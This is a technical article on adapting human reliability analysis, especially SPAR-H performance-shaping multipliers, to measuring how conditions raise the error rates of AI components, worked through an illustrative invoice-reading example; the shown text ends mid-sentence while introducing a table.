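# Measuring how conditions change the error rates of AI components: experimental designs and their limits

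## How human reliability analysis adjusts error rates, and what can be measured for AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk analysis that estimates how likely people are to fail at a defined task, such as isolating a leaking steam generator within a time limit. Analysts use it mainly in industries where a mistake can lead to a major accident, especially nuclear power, where its estimates feed into calculations of the chance of reactor damage. In most HRA methods, the analyst starts with a standard error rate for the type of task, then adjusts it for conditions such as limited time, poor written procedures or heavy stress. Practitioners call these conditions performance-shaping factors.

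An AI component, meaning a learned model that does one defined job inside a larger system, also fails more often under some conditions. For example, a language model that reads the amount payable from invoices may do well when an invoice shows a single total and worse when it also shows last month's balance. This example and any figures used with it are invented. HRA practitioners have long estimated how much such complications affect operators, largely from expert judgment. An engineer can measure the effect on the model by running thousands of invoices through it with and without the second amount and counting the errors.

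### The multiplier model

The failure probability of a task is the share of attempts that would fail if the attempts went on indefinitely under the same conditions. For a person doing the task, HRA practitioners speak of the human error probability, or HEP. The multiplier model calculates it as

$$\text{HEP} = p_0 \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k$$

where $p_0$ is the base rate, the failure probability when every condition is at its reference level, and each $m$ is the multiplier for one condition. A multiplier of 5 makes failure five times as likely, a multiplier of 0.5 halves it, and a multiplier of 1 changes nothing.

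SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a widely used method of this kind. Its developers released it in 1995 for a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) programme and revised it in 1999 and 2005. It has only two base rates: 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers detecting a problem and deciding what to do, and 0.001 for action, such as operating a switch. The 2005 version has eight performance-shaping factors, each with a few levels. Under the NRC's step-by-step guidance, the analyst classes the task as diagnosis, action or both, rates each factor, and multiplies the base rate by the values assigned to those ratings. Two further steps account for dependence between failures and set a minimum value for the result.

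Suppose a crew must diagnose a fault under high stress (multiplier 2) with poor procedures (multiplier 5), and everything else is normal. The HEP is 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10, or one failure in ten. For an action under the same conditions, it is 0.001 × 2 × 5 = 0.01. The product can also exceed 1, the maximum for a probability. Diagnosing a highly complex fault (5) under extreme stress (5) with no procedures (50) gives 0.01 × 5 × 5 × 50 = 12.5. SPAR-H has an adjustment factor, which *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* describes as a guard against double counting.

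### Where the SPAR-H numbers came from

For years, SPAR-H's documentation did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman (2007) reconstructed this history in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*; Blackman had co-written the method's 1995 version. The main source was an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose 1983 handbook contains tables of error probabilities for control-room tasks. The diagnosis base rate is THERP's median error probability for a control-room diagnosis within 30 minutes. The action base rate comes from a 1975 reactor safety study, which estimated the probability of operating a switch by mistake, and several simple THERP tasks have the same value.

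The multipliers required more interpretation. For four of the six factors in the 1995 version, the developers judged which THERP task or scenario best matched each SPAR-H level and derived the multiplier from that task or scenario's value. Some matches were loose. For example, THERP suggests that people checking work fail about twice as often without written procedures, but the 1995 multiplier for absent procedures was 10. In the 2005 version, the multiplier was 50 and corresponded to a different THERP entry.

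Two factors had no ready counterpart in THERP. The developers found little evidence on how degrees of impairment affect unfitness for duty, so they adopted a deliberately conservative screening value of 25. They gave poor crew dynamics a multiplier of 10, the value already used for poor training and for no procedures, because they expected a crew that communicates badly to do about as badly as a crew in either of those conditions. The later revisions replaced both numbers.

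| Condition | Multiplier, 1995 | Multiplier for diagnosis, 2005 | Basis according to Boring and Blackman |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress | 2 | 2 | THERP values, matched by judgment |
| Procedures available but poor | 5 | 5 | THERP values, matched by judgment |
| Procedures absent | 10 | 50 | Different THERP entries in the two versions |
| Unfit for duty | 25 | None: HEP set to 1 | Conservative screening value |
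| Poor crew dynamics, later "work processes" | 10 | 2 | Analogy with poor training; later, values from another HRA method |
| Procedures organised by symptom | No such level | 0.5 | Extrapolation from the harmful levels |

Symptom-based procedures are among the favourable conditions, with multipliers below 1, that the developers added from 1999 on. THERP had no formula for crediting good conditions, and Boring and Blackman write that experts inferred these multipliers without a direct link to THERP or to empirical data. Boring and Blackman's own mapping does, however, match the credit for extra time to THERP entries. Data are also scarce for extreme stress, under which the error probability for diagnosis is 0.25 in THERP and 0.05 in SPAR-H. The THERP handbook notes this scarcity, which arises because experiments on people under such stress are difficult and raise ethical objections.

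Multiplying the numbers together is a harder problem than having experts choose them by analogy, since numbers chosen that way may still be about right. Boring and Blackman repeat a warning from the SPAR-H documentation that the underlying data may not behave multiplicatively and that the factors may not act independently. The formula assumes that poor procedures raise the failure probability fivefold whether the crew is calm or under stress. If stress makes a bad procedure much harder to follow, the true probability for the two together is higher than the product. It is lower if one difficulty already accounts for most of the failures the other would have caused. Boring and Blackman left this as a question for empirical study. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, found interdependence in almost every published set of factors and few methods that account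 for it. Despite these problems, the general approach has lasted, and IDHEAS-ECA, a later NRC method, still calculates an HEP from a list of performance-influencing factors. Researchers have also tried to base the numbers on data, through regressions on nuclear simulator records and Bayesian updating of SPAR-H, which later sections cover.

### Tests against simulator crews

Analysts can also compare a method's predictions with what operators do. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) did this on the training simulator of an American nuclear plant. Nine teams of analysts, each using one of four methods or a close variant, visited the plant, interviewed trainers and predicted the human error probability (HEP) for defined failures in three accident scenarios. Four licensed crews then worked through the scenarios, except that one crew missed the last scenario because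 of simulator problems. The assessors summarised the predictions before seeing any crew results, so the results could not influence their summaries.

The right-hand column of the table below shows the uncertainty that remains after so few trials. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a rule that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, often 95%. Forester and colleagues used the Bayesian counterpart, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true probability, given the counts and a deliberately vague starting assumption.

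| Task | Crews that failed | 90% range for the HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump in time | 4 of 4 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator in a complicated accident | 3 of 4 | 0.35 to 0.95 |
| Start emergency cooling by "bleed and feed" | 0 of 4 | 0.0005 to 0.36 |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator in a standard accident | 0 of 3 | 0.0006 to 0.44 |

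(Forester and colleagues print 0.036 as the upper end of the third range. That is below the median they give, 0.052, so the decimal point must have slipped.)

The analysts mostly ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, though many underestimated the hardest one. Their probability estimates agreed less well. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less for most of the events. Across all nine teams, estimates differed by a factor of roughly 10 to 30, except on the easiest task, where they differed by a factor of about 1,000. Liao and colleagues interpret the spread on the easiest task as disagreement about the error rate under good conditions, which is the base rate in the multiplier model.

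Much of the disagreement arose because the methods left analysts to decide which factor should cover a given difficulty, how severely to rate it, how long an action would take and whether to give credit for a crew catching its own mistake. Forester and colleagues found that two teams sometimes reached similar totals for different reasons, so agreement on the final number was weaker evidence than it looked.

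Four crews are enough to expose a bad prediction about a task that nearly everyone fails. An analyst who gave the coolant pump task an HEP of 0.01, for example, was almost certainly wrong. But four crews are too few to check the small probabilities that fill a risk assessment. Four independent crews will all succeed about 66% of the time if the true HEP is 0.1, 96% if it is 0.01, and 99.6% if it is 0.001, so four successes are consistent with all three values. Adding crews narrows the uncertainty slowly. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) analysed 14 crews in one group of scenarios and 10 in another, at a research simulator in Norway. When none of 10 crews failed, the range for the HEP still spanned about three orders of magnitude. When 7 of 10 failed, it spanned a factor of two.

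Neither study could check any individual multiplier. The closest comparison involves the ruptured steam generator, which three of four crews failed to isolate in time in the complicated accident and none of three failed to isolate in time in the standard one. These counts don't yield a multiplier, because the observed failure rate in the standard accident was zero. The complicated accident also differed in several ways, including a limit of 40 minutes where the standard scenario allowed two to three hours, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of complexity.

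### What an experiment on an AI component can do

A crew remembers an accident scenario it has been through, so nobody can test that crew on the same scenario again as if it were new. An engineer can reset a language model between runs, so that nothing carries over from one invoice to the next, and can run many copies in parallel. Rerunning the same invoice also shows how much the answer varies when the input stays the same.

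The larger gain is random assignment, in which a random draw decides whether each test invoice includes the second amount. In ordinary use, invoices with two amounts might come mostly from suppliers who also send poor scans, so a simple comparison of error rates would mix the effects of the two problems. Random assignment splits the poor scans about equally between the two groups, apart from chance. If failures then differ by more than chance would produce, the second amount caused the difference.

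Some published figures on AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, compare error rates without random assignment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a coding agent running on GPT-4, now an old model, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure probability after a failed edit was therefore 42.8%, about 4.5 times the overall 9.5%. Task difficulty may explain part of this association, as the paper cautions for observational results of this kind, because hard tasks produce more first failures and more later ones.

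Suppose that the invoice model misreads 20 of 1,000 different invoices without the second amount and 60 of another 1,000 with it. The estimated failure probabilities are 0.02 and 0.06, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.013 to 0.031 and 0.047 to 0.076, and the estimated multiplier is 3. Statisticians often work instead with the odds of failure, which are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing, or p/(1 − p). Here the odds are 0.0204 and 0.0638, close to the probabilities because failures are uncommon, but at a failure probability of 0.9 the odds are 9. The logarithm of the odds is −3.89 without the second amount and −2.75 with it. This logarithmic scale has no upper or lower limit, and a value of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. An analyst can add the effects of any number of conditions on this scale without getting a probability above 1, whereas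 SPAR-H's raw product did exceed 1.

Despite these advantages, a multiplier measured on an AI model applies more narrowly than a SPAR-H multiplier, which is meant to describe operators in general. A multiplier of 3 for the invoice model describes one version of one model with one set of instructions, and a thousand copies of it are still a single operator. Developers also replace models often. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, a University of Washington page, says that adjustments that improve results with one model version often help less or backfire with newer ones. That observation concerns improvements, not error multipliers, but it gives a reason to doubt that a multiplier will hold for later versions. Rare failures are also hard to measure. At a failure probability of 0.001, a test of 1,000 invoices will contain one failure on average and none about 37% of the time,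 so the engineer has the same problem as the simulator studies, but at lower failure probabilities.

The experiment measures the size of the effect, so people don't have to estimate it, but other steps still require judgment. Someone has to decide which conditions are worth testing, and later whether a real invoice with a faint handwritten note counts as having a second amount. The simulator studies suggest that competent people will disagree about such ratings.

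### Proposals to apply shaping factors to AI

Most published work that combines HRA and AI studies human error. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) covers AI mainly as a way to detect human errors, update HEPs as conditions change and simulate human behaviour. *KRAIL* (2024), for example, uses a language model to estimate base error probabilities for human tasks.

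Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider treating an AI system as part of an existing factor, such as the quality of the human-machine interface, the complexity of the task or the operator's training, but object that nobody set the values of those factors with AI in mind. Their preferred solution, if analysts keep to traditional HRA, is a new set of task types and context factors made for AI systems. They offer no numbers for it, and they still want to calculate the error probability of the person working with the system.

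Two other papers do study the AI system itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) borrows from human-factors methods to trace an incident back through a chain of causes, including "contextual factors", the external conditions at the time. These resemble performance-shaping factors, but the framework explains past incidents and assigns no rates to them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) puts numerical bounds on the reliability of a system of several language-model agents, using evidence about each agent, the rule that combines their answers and the way people use the system. It does not use a multiplier for each condition.

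As of October 2026, there seems to be no published set of measured multipliers for AI components comparable to the SPAR-H table. The data for calculating them may be more common than this suggests, since any test that reports a model's errors on the same inputs with and without some disturbance provides the two failure rates needed for a multiplier.

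## Defining the failure, the conditions and the inputs

Dividing one failure rate by another gives a multiplier that depends on what the engineer counted as a failure, which inputs they used, and what comparison they made. Drug trials raise the same problem, and drug companies have widely adopted a framework that makes researchers define the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate. Training material from the ICH, an international body that harmonises drug regulation, defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that reflects the clinical question. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists five components: the population, the treatments, the outcome, the summary measure, and a way of handling events that interfere with the outcome, such as a patient stopping the drug.

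Binette and Reiter adapted the framework to machine learning in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024). They observe that many evaluators compute a score on a test set without defining the wider quantity the score estimates.

### The invoice study

The invoice reader receives an image of an invoice and fixed instructions to return the amount payable. The engineer wants to know how two conditions change its failure probability. One is whether the invoice also shows a second amount, which is always last month's balance, marked as paid. The other is whether the scan is clean or noisy. A noisy scan is the clean image with a fixed quantity of random speckle and a slight tilt added. The reference levels are no second amount and a clean scan. All figures for this study are illustrative.

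The words "marked as paid" matter because an unpaid balance might belong in the amount payable, and adding one could then change the correct answer as well as the difficulty.

O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, describes this kind of set-up for testers in the U.S. Department of Defense. In her terms, a factor is a variable that may affect the outcome, and its levels are the values it takes. Her suggested levels for scan quality run from a file created digitally to a low-quality scan. She divides distractor documents into those that would be relevant in a different context, those that take reasoning to rule out, and those that are irrelevant. Last month's balance is of the first type, because it was the right answer a month ago.

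O'Brien groups the factors under users, tasks, documents, the system and its answers, and warns that even a simple system has more factors than anyone can test. The answers group needs care because correctness and consistency are results of the test, so an engineer can't set them beforehand the way they can set the quality of a scan.

### How each choice changes the multiplier

Suppose the engineer runs 1,000 clean invoices without a second amount and 1,000 with one. Without it, the model returns 20 wrong amounts and gives no usable answer 10 times, because it refuses, runs out of time or returns text with no number in it. With it, there are 40 wrong amounts and 60 missing answers. The same runs give very different multipliers:

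| What the engineer compares | Comparison rate | Rate with a second amount | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amounts, per invoice | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| Amounts wrong by more than €10, per invoice | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0 |
| Wrong amounts and missing answers, per invoice | 3.0% | 10.0% | 3.3 |
| At least one wrong amount in a batch of 50 | 63.6% | 87.0% | 1.4 |
| Wrong amounts, against an ordinary mix in which 30% of invoices have a second amount | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.5 |

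A missing answer sends the invoice to a clerk, while a wrong amount leads to a wrong payment. The engineer therefore counts only wrong amounts as failures, but reports missing answers separately so that a model that refuses every hard invoice doesn't look accurate. In its clinical guidance, the FDA, the U.S. drug regulator, calls for a similar decision about patients who stop the assigned treatment, take another one or die.

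All 1,000 invoices stay in each denominator. Dropping the missing answers would give 20 out of 990 and 40 out of 940, a multiplier of 2.1. The multiplier would change little, but the two groups would no longer be random, because the second amount helped to determine which invoices remained.

Severity can matter more. In the table, the second amount causes no additional small errors, such as a misread cent, but five times as many large ones.

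**Unit.** A call is one request to the model, a task is one invoice, and a session is a run of tasks, such as a day's batch. The multiplier for a batch of 50, calculated by treating failures as independent, is low because most batches contain an error even without the second amount. Retries can raise the multiplier. If the software asks up to three times for a usable number and the calls fail independently, a condition that doubles the rate of unusable answers per call multiplies the rate per invoice by eight. Repeated calls on the same image probably aren't independent, so the engineer should measure the error rate per invoice directly. O'Brien also tells testers to check that earlier prompts don't remain in the context window, the text the model takes into account, where they could affect later answers.

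**Population.** The multiplier depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the second amount raises the failure rate from 1% to 3% on printed invoices and from 10% to 12% on handwritten ones. If 90% of the invoices are printed, the overall rate rises from 1.9% to 3.9%, a multiplier of 2.1. If half are printed, the multiplier is 1.4. A later section covers how to weight such groups by real use.

The engineer must also decide whether the result is about these invoices or about all invoices like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the U.S. standards agency, addresses this kind of problem. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in accuracy on a fixed set of questions but not over the wider population of similar questions. The estimates for the fixed set and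 the wider population can be nearly the same, but the second is more uncertain because the questions were chosen partly by chance.

A sample can also miss the inputs that matter most. Binette and Reiter repeatedly drew 2,000 districts from Californian housing data and compared two methods of predicting house prices. The worse method had about seven times the average squared error of the better one, yet it scored better on a standard check of the sample in 75% of draws. The check was nearly unbiased, so a minority of draws must have contained very large errors that were absent from the rest.

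**System.** The configuration under test includes the model version, its instructions and the surrounding software, such as the program that resizes the image and the one that extracts the number from the reply. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for recording this, with entries for the exact model version, the full text of the prompt, the limits on length and retries, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. For a model that runs on a provider's servers, the engineer also records the date of access, since the provider may change the model without changing its name.

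Differences in computing infrastructure can change results even at temperature zero, a setting that people often choose to get repeatable output. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a finding of shifts of up to nine percentage points. If the two groups ran on different machines, a shift a quarter of that size would hide the two-point effect of the second amount.

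The engineer should test the configuration that the company uses. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national and regional bodies, separates this aim from measuring the most a model can do. Evaluators may tune the prompt for the second aim, but a multiplier measured with a tuned prompt may not apply to the invoice reader in service.

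### Conditions to assign and conditions to measure

An engineer can assign a condition by adding it to an input or leaving it out while everything else stays the same. For example, the engineer can print a second amount on any invoice. The engineer can't assign a document's inherent difficulty, because making a crowded invoice with handwritten corrections easy to read would turn it into a different invoice. Difficulty can only be measured, such as by timing how long clerks take to find the total.

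Random assignment supports a causal claim, such as "adding a paid balance to invoices of this kind doubles the rate of wrong amounts". If the company only measures a condition, such as how long clerks take on each invoice, it can still use it to predict where the model will fail more often and decide which invoices a person should check. But it couldn't conclude that a simpler layout would reduce errors, because invoices that take longer may differ from the rest in other ways too.

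The engineer can combine the two by randomly assigning the second amount among easy invoices and, separately, among hard ones. This gives a causal multiplier for each group. If the multiplier is larger for hard invoices, the second amount does more harm there, but the reason could be the difficulty itself or something that tends to accompany it. The measure of difficulty must come from outside the test. If the engineer labeled invoices hard because the model had failed on them, hard invoices would have a high failure rate by definition.

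Scan quality can be either kind of condition. The engineer can assign speckle, but real bad scans also have folds, stamps and shadows, so the effect of speckle may be smaller or larger than that of a real bad scan. The engineer could assign something closer to the real condition by printing the invoices and scanning each on a good machine and a bad one, but this would cost more.

### When the grader makes mistakes

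The grader is the program, model or person that marks each answer right or wrong. A program can compare an invoice amount with the answer key, but it may reject "1.250,00" when the key writes the same amount as "1250.00". For open-ended tasks, evaluators often use another language model as the grader.

Suppose the true failure rates are 2% and 4%, and the grader catches every failure but also marks 2% of correct answers as failures. The observed rates are

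$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0396 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.02 = 0.0592$$

so a true multiplier of 2 appears as 1.5. The false alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates, which pulls their ratio toward 1, while the difference between them hardly changes. Missed failures have another effect. A grader that overlooked half the failures and raised no false alarms would report 1% and 2%, which gives the right multiplier and the wrong rates.

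If $s$ is the share of true failures that the grader flags and $f$ the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake, the observed rate $p$ and the true rate $\pi$ are related by

$$p = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval. To estimate $s$ and $f$, people mark a sample of answers by hand and compare their marks with the grader's. With $s = 1$ and $f = 0.02$, the formula corrects measured rates of 3.96% and 5.92% to the true rates of 2% and 4%.

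The accuracy of the correction depends on the hand-checked sample. If people check 500 correct answers and find that the grader flagged 10, the estimate of $f$ is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. Across that range the corrected multiplier runs from 1.7 to more than 6, before accounting for chance in the main experiment. An estimate of $f$ above 3.96% would make the corrected base rate negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates on film data were negative, where one of the grader's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples.

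When failures are rare, the engineer can do better by checking every answer that the grader flags. In the example, the grader flags about 99 of the 2,000 answers, and checking them all removes the false alarms. The engineer can then estimate how many failures the grader missed by checking a random sample of the remaining answers, although the sample must be large if misses are rare. The checkers should not see the condition or the grader's verdict, because either might sway them.

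The hand check must also use the same unit as the failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle transactions, had an estimate that a grader caught about 0.2 of failure patterns, but the correction needed the share of failing conversation turns that the grader caught. The paper therefore presents its corrected figures only as an illustration. In its main batch, the grader flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a failure rate from that.

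The problem is worse when the grader's errors depend on the condition. Suppose the second amount has no effect and the true rate is 2% with or without it. But when the invoice shows a second amount, the model tends to add a remark about the old balance, and the grader wrongly rejects 4% of correct answers instead of 2%. The observed rates are again 3.96% and 5.92%, the same as when the true rate doubled, so the main experiment can't distinguish a real effect from a fault in the grader. The engineer needs a separate hand-checked sample for each level.

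Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an equivalent failure when comparing two models on biology questions. He measures the quality of a grader by $s - f$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. One grader scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, so using a single hand-checked sample to correct the results for both models could give a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. The same algebra applies to two levels of a condition. Fiedler's graders were poor, but a grader with a high score can still distort the comparison when failures are rare; the one that turned a multiplier of 2 into 1.5 scores 0.98.

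The order of grading can create such a difference too. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) assumes that when a model grades answers in batches, each verdict depends partly on its earlier ones, and this assumption predicted the patterns in 100 new batches well. If all the noisy scans went into one batch, that dependence could look like an effect of noise. Shuffling the answers before grading prevents this.

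### Fixing the plan before the runs

Most of these choices have a reasonable alternative, and an engineer who makes them after seeing the results may favour the ones that give the expected multiplier. Researchers guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, with a date, before they collect the data.

Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter in an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. She varied the model, the instructions, the distance of the number, the way the prompt introduced it, the question and the treatment of outliers, which gave 2,430 combinations. Some showed no anchoring, some showed estimates moving away from the number, and some showed more anchoring than people usually show. Part of this spread comes from treating each of five questions as a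 separate study, whereas most researchers would average them. Even so, someone who chose a combination after seeing the results could have reported almost any conclusion.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025, *Large Language Model Hacking*) studied language models as labellers of text, a job close to grading. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. By choosing a model and one of a few prompt wordings, a researcher could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the true effects. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so no style of prompt was reliably safe. Stronger models made fewer such errors, and current ones may do better than those of 2025. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical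 significance, where a small multiplier often falls.

For the invoice study, the engineer would register the hypothesis that a second amount raises the rate of wrong amounts, along with the definitions above and the number of runs. The plan would exclude an invoice only if two clerks, working before any run, disagreed about the amount payable. It would also specify the effect measure (discussed in the next section) and include details of any pilot runs, such as how many prompts the engineer tried.

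Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a pleasing result and leave the other attempts unreported. Her reply is convincing when the search stays hidden, as it usually does. Preregistration can't stop someone from searching first and then registering the version that worked, though requiring an account of the pilot runs would force that person to lie to hide the search. Registering a prompt also doesn't make it typical of other prompts, so an engineer who wants a broader claim can register several and commit to reporting them all.

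Two recent papers made such a commitment. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, developed its claims on one part of the data, recorded the numerical range expected for each, and then scored the rest of the data once. Nine of the 13 claims held exactly as specified. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) named the machine, graphics card and driver, and stated that any recorded departure would make every claim "descriptive only". A departure occurred, so the paper presents none of that study's results as confirmed.

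## Choosing a ratio, an odds ratio or a difference

In the invoice study, the rate of wrong amounts was 2% without a second amount and 4% with one. If $p_0$ is the failure probability without the condition and $p_1$ the probability with it, the engineer has three common ways to compare them:

| Measure | Definition | Value for 2% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio (the multiplier) | $p_1/p_0$ | 2.00 |
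| Odds ratio | $\dfrac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$ | 2.04 |
| Risk difference | $p_1-p_0$ | 2 percentage points |

The risk difference is useful for decisions about cost. If 10,000 invoices a month show a second amount, that amount causes about 200 extra wrong payments, and the company can compare their cost with the price of software that blanks out old balances. The risk ratio alone isn't enough for this comparison because, as *What's the Risk* points out, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% has the same risk ratio as a rise from 45% to 90%.

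The risk ratio suits an analyst who knows the base rate in a new setting and wants a quick estimate of the rate with the condition. SPAR-H analysts use their multipliers this way. The odds ratio is more useful for combining several conditions, because the resulting error rate stays below 1. But an odds ratio tells a manager little by itself, and people often read it as a risk ratio. This misreading does no harm when the error rates are 2% and 4%, but an odds ratio of 4 applied to a base rate of 50% gives 80%, which is only 1.6 times as many failures. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, checked 193 drug and treatment trials with a yes-or-no main outcome. Twenty-four reported an odds ratio, and in five of those it differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

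The risk ratio also depends on whether the engineer counts failures or successes. The second amount doubles the failures but cuts the successes by only 2%, from 98% to 96%. The ratio of the success rates, here 0.98, is called the survival ratio, a term from medicine. Swapping failures and successes only inverts the odds ratio, from 2.04 to 1/2.04.

### Where multipliers break

A risk ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate, as *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* explains. For SPAR-H's diagnosis base rate of 0.01, the limit is 100, but a crew with no procedures (50), a highly complex fault (5) and high stress (2) has a combined factor of 500, which gives an impossible 5. SPAR-H's correction replaces the plain product $pk$, where $p$ is the base rate and $k$ the combined factor, with

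$$p' = \frac{pk}{p(k-1)+1}$$

For this crew, $p'$ = 5 / (0.01 × 499 + 1) = 5 / 5.99 = 0.83. To see what the formula does, subtract $p'$ from 1:

$$1-p' = \frac{p(k-1)+1-pk}{p(k-1)+1} = \frac{1-p}{p(k-1)+1}$$

Dividing $p'$ by $1-p'$ cancels the denominators and leaves

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The correction therefore uses the combined factor $k$ as an odds ratio, so it multiplies the odds of failure rather than the probability.

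SPAR-H's documents differ on when to apply the correction. The 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, applies it when the analyst has rated three or more factors as worse than normal. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) applies it when the plain product would exceed 1. Under either rule, a worse situation can get a lower error estimate. With no procedures (50) and high stress (2), the plain product is exactly 1.00, and neither rule applies the correction. If the crew also has poor work processes (2), both rules apply it, and the estimate falls to 0.67.

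Using the formula every time would remove the jump and barely change small estimates. For example, a factor of 5 would give 0.048 instead of 0.05. The 0.83 would still not be a measured value, because the formula guarantees only that the result is a valid probability. Experiments would have to show whether difficulties combine by multiplying the odds.

### Why an odds ratio changes when items are averaged

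In another illustrative example, two equally large groups of invoices have base rates of 2% (easy invoices) and 50% (hard invoices), and a condition has an odds ratio of 4 in each group.

| Invoices | Without the condition | With it | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.0% | 7.5% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 points |
| Hard | 50.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 30.0 points |
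| Both together | 26.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 17.8 points |

The drop from 4 to 2.2 comes from the curved relation between odds and probability. Multiplying the odds by 4 changes a moderate probability a lot but a very small one very little. It would raise a failure probability of 26% to 58%. But no invoice in the example has that probability, and half of them are near zero, where the same odds ratio adds only a few percentage points. Confounding can't explain the drop, because each group supplies half the invoices both with and without the condition.

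Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is always a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, show that the risk difference is collapsible, with each subgroup weighted by its size. The risk ratio weights each subgroup by its share of the failures that would occur without the condition. Hard invoices account for 25 of every 26 such failures, so the overall risk ratio of 1.7 is close to their 1.6. The odds ratio is not collapsible. It is 4 in both subgroups, so any weighted average would also be 4, but its overall value is 2.2.

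This matters for anyone who fits a logistic regression in which each item has its own level of difficulty (explained in a later section). The coefficient for the condition in such a model is the logarithm of the odds ratio for a given item, so the model would give an odds ratio of 4 here, while the pooled counts give 2.2. Both numbers are correct, but it is a mistake to apply the model's 4 to the overall base rate of 26%, which predicts 58% failures when the true rate is 43.8%.

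To get average probabilities from the model, the engineer calculates a failure probability for every item, first without the condition and then with it, and averages each set:

$$\bar p_x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i+\beta x)}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the log odds of failure for item $i$ without the condition, $\beta$ is the coefficient, and $x$ is 0 without the condition and 1 with it. In the example, $a_i$ is −3.89 for easy invoices and 0 for hard ones, $\beta$ is 1.39, and the average failure rates are 26.0% without the condition and 43.8% with it. If the engineer averaged the difficulties before applying the formula, the results would be 12.5% and 36.4%, which are the failure rates for an invoice of average difficulty. For a claim about invoices beyond the test set, the engineer has to average over the range of difficulties expected in use. Repeating the calculation with many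 plausible values of the coefficients gives a confidence interval.

An averaged odds ratio can therefore differ between two test sets even if the condition has the same odds ratio for every item in both. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) demonstrates this for patients and contrasts it with a model in which everyone has the same risk ratio, so the averaged risk ratio does not depend on the mix of patients. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) traces the bias from pooling odds ratios across studies when risk varies more among the participants in some studies than in others.

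### Which measure carries over to new inputs

An engineer who has measured 2% and 4% on one set of invoices may want to predict the effect on another set with a different base rate. Doctors do this whenever they apply a trial result to a patient who is sicker than the people in the trial. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) notes that two standard sources of medical guidance, the Cochrane Handbook and GRADE, tell them to multiply the patient's own baseline risk by the risk ratio. That works only if the risk ratio stays the same across patients. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) lists, for each of many measures, a function that turns a base rate and an effect into a new failure probability. Applied to the invoice result, four of these assumptions predict the following failure rates with a second amount:

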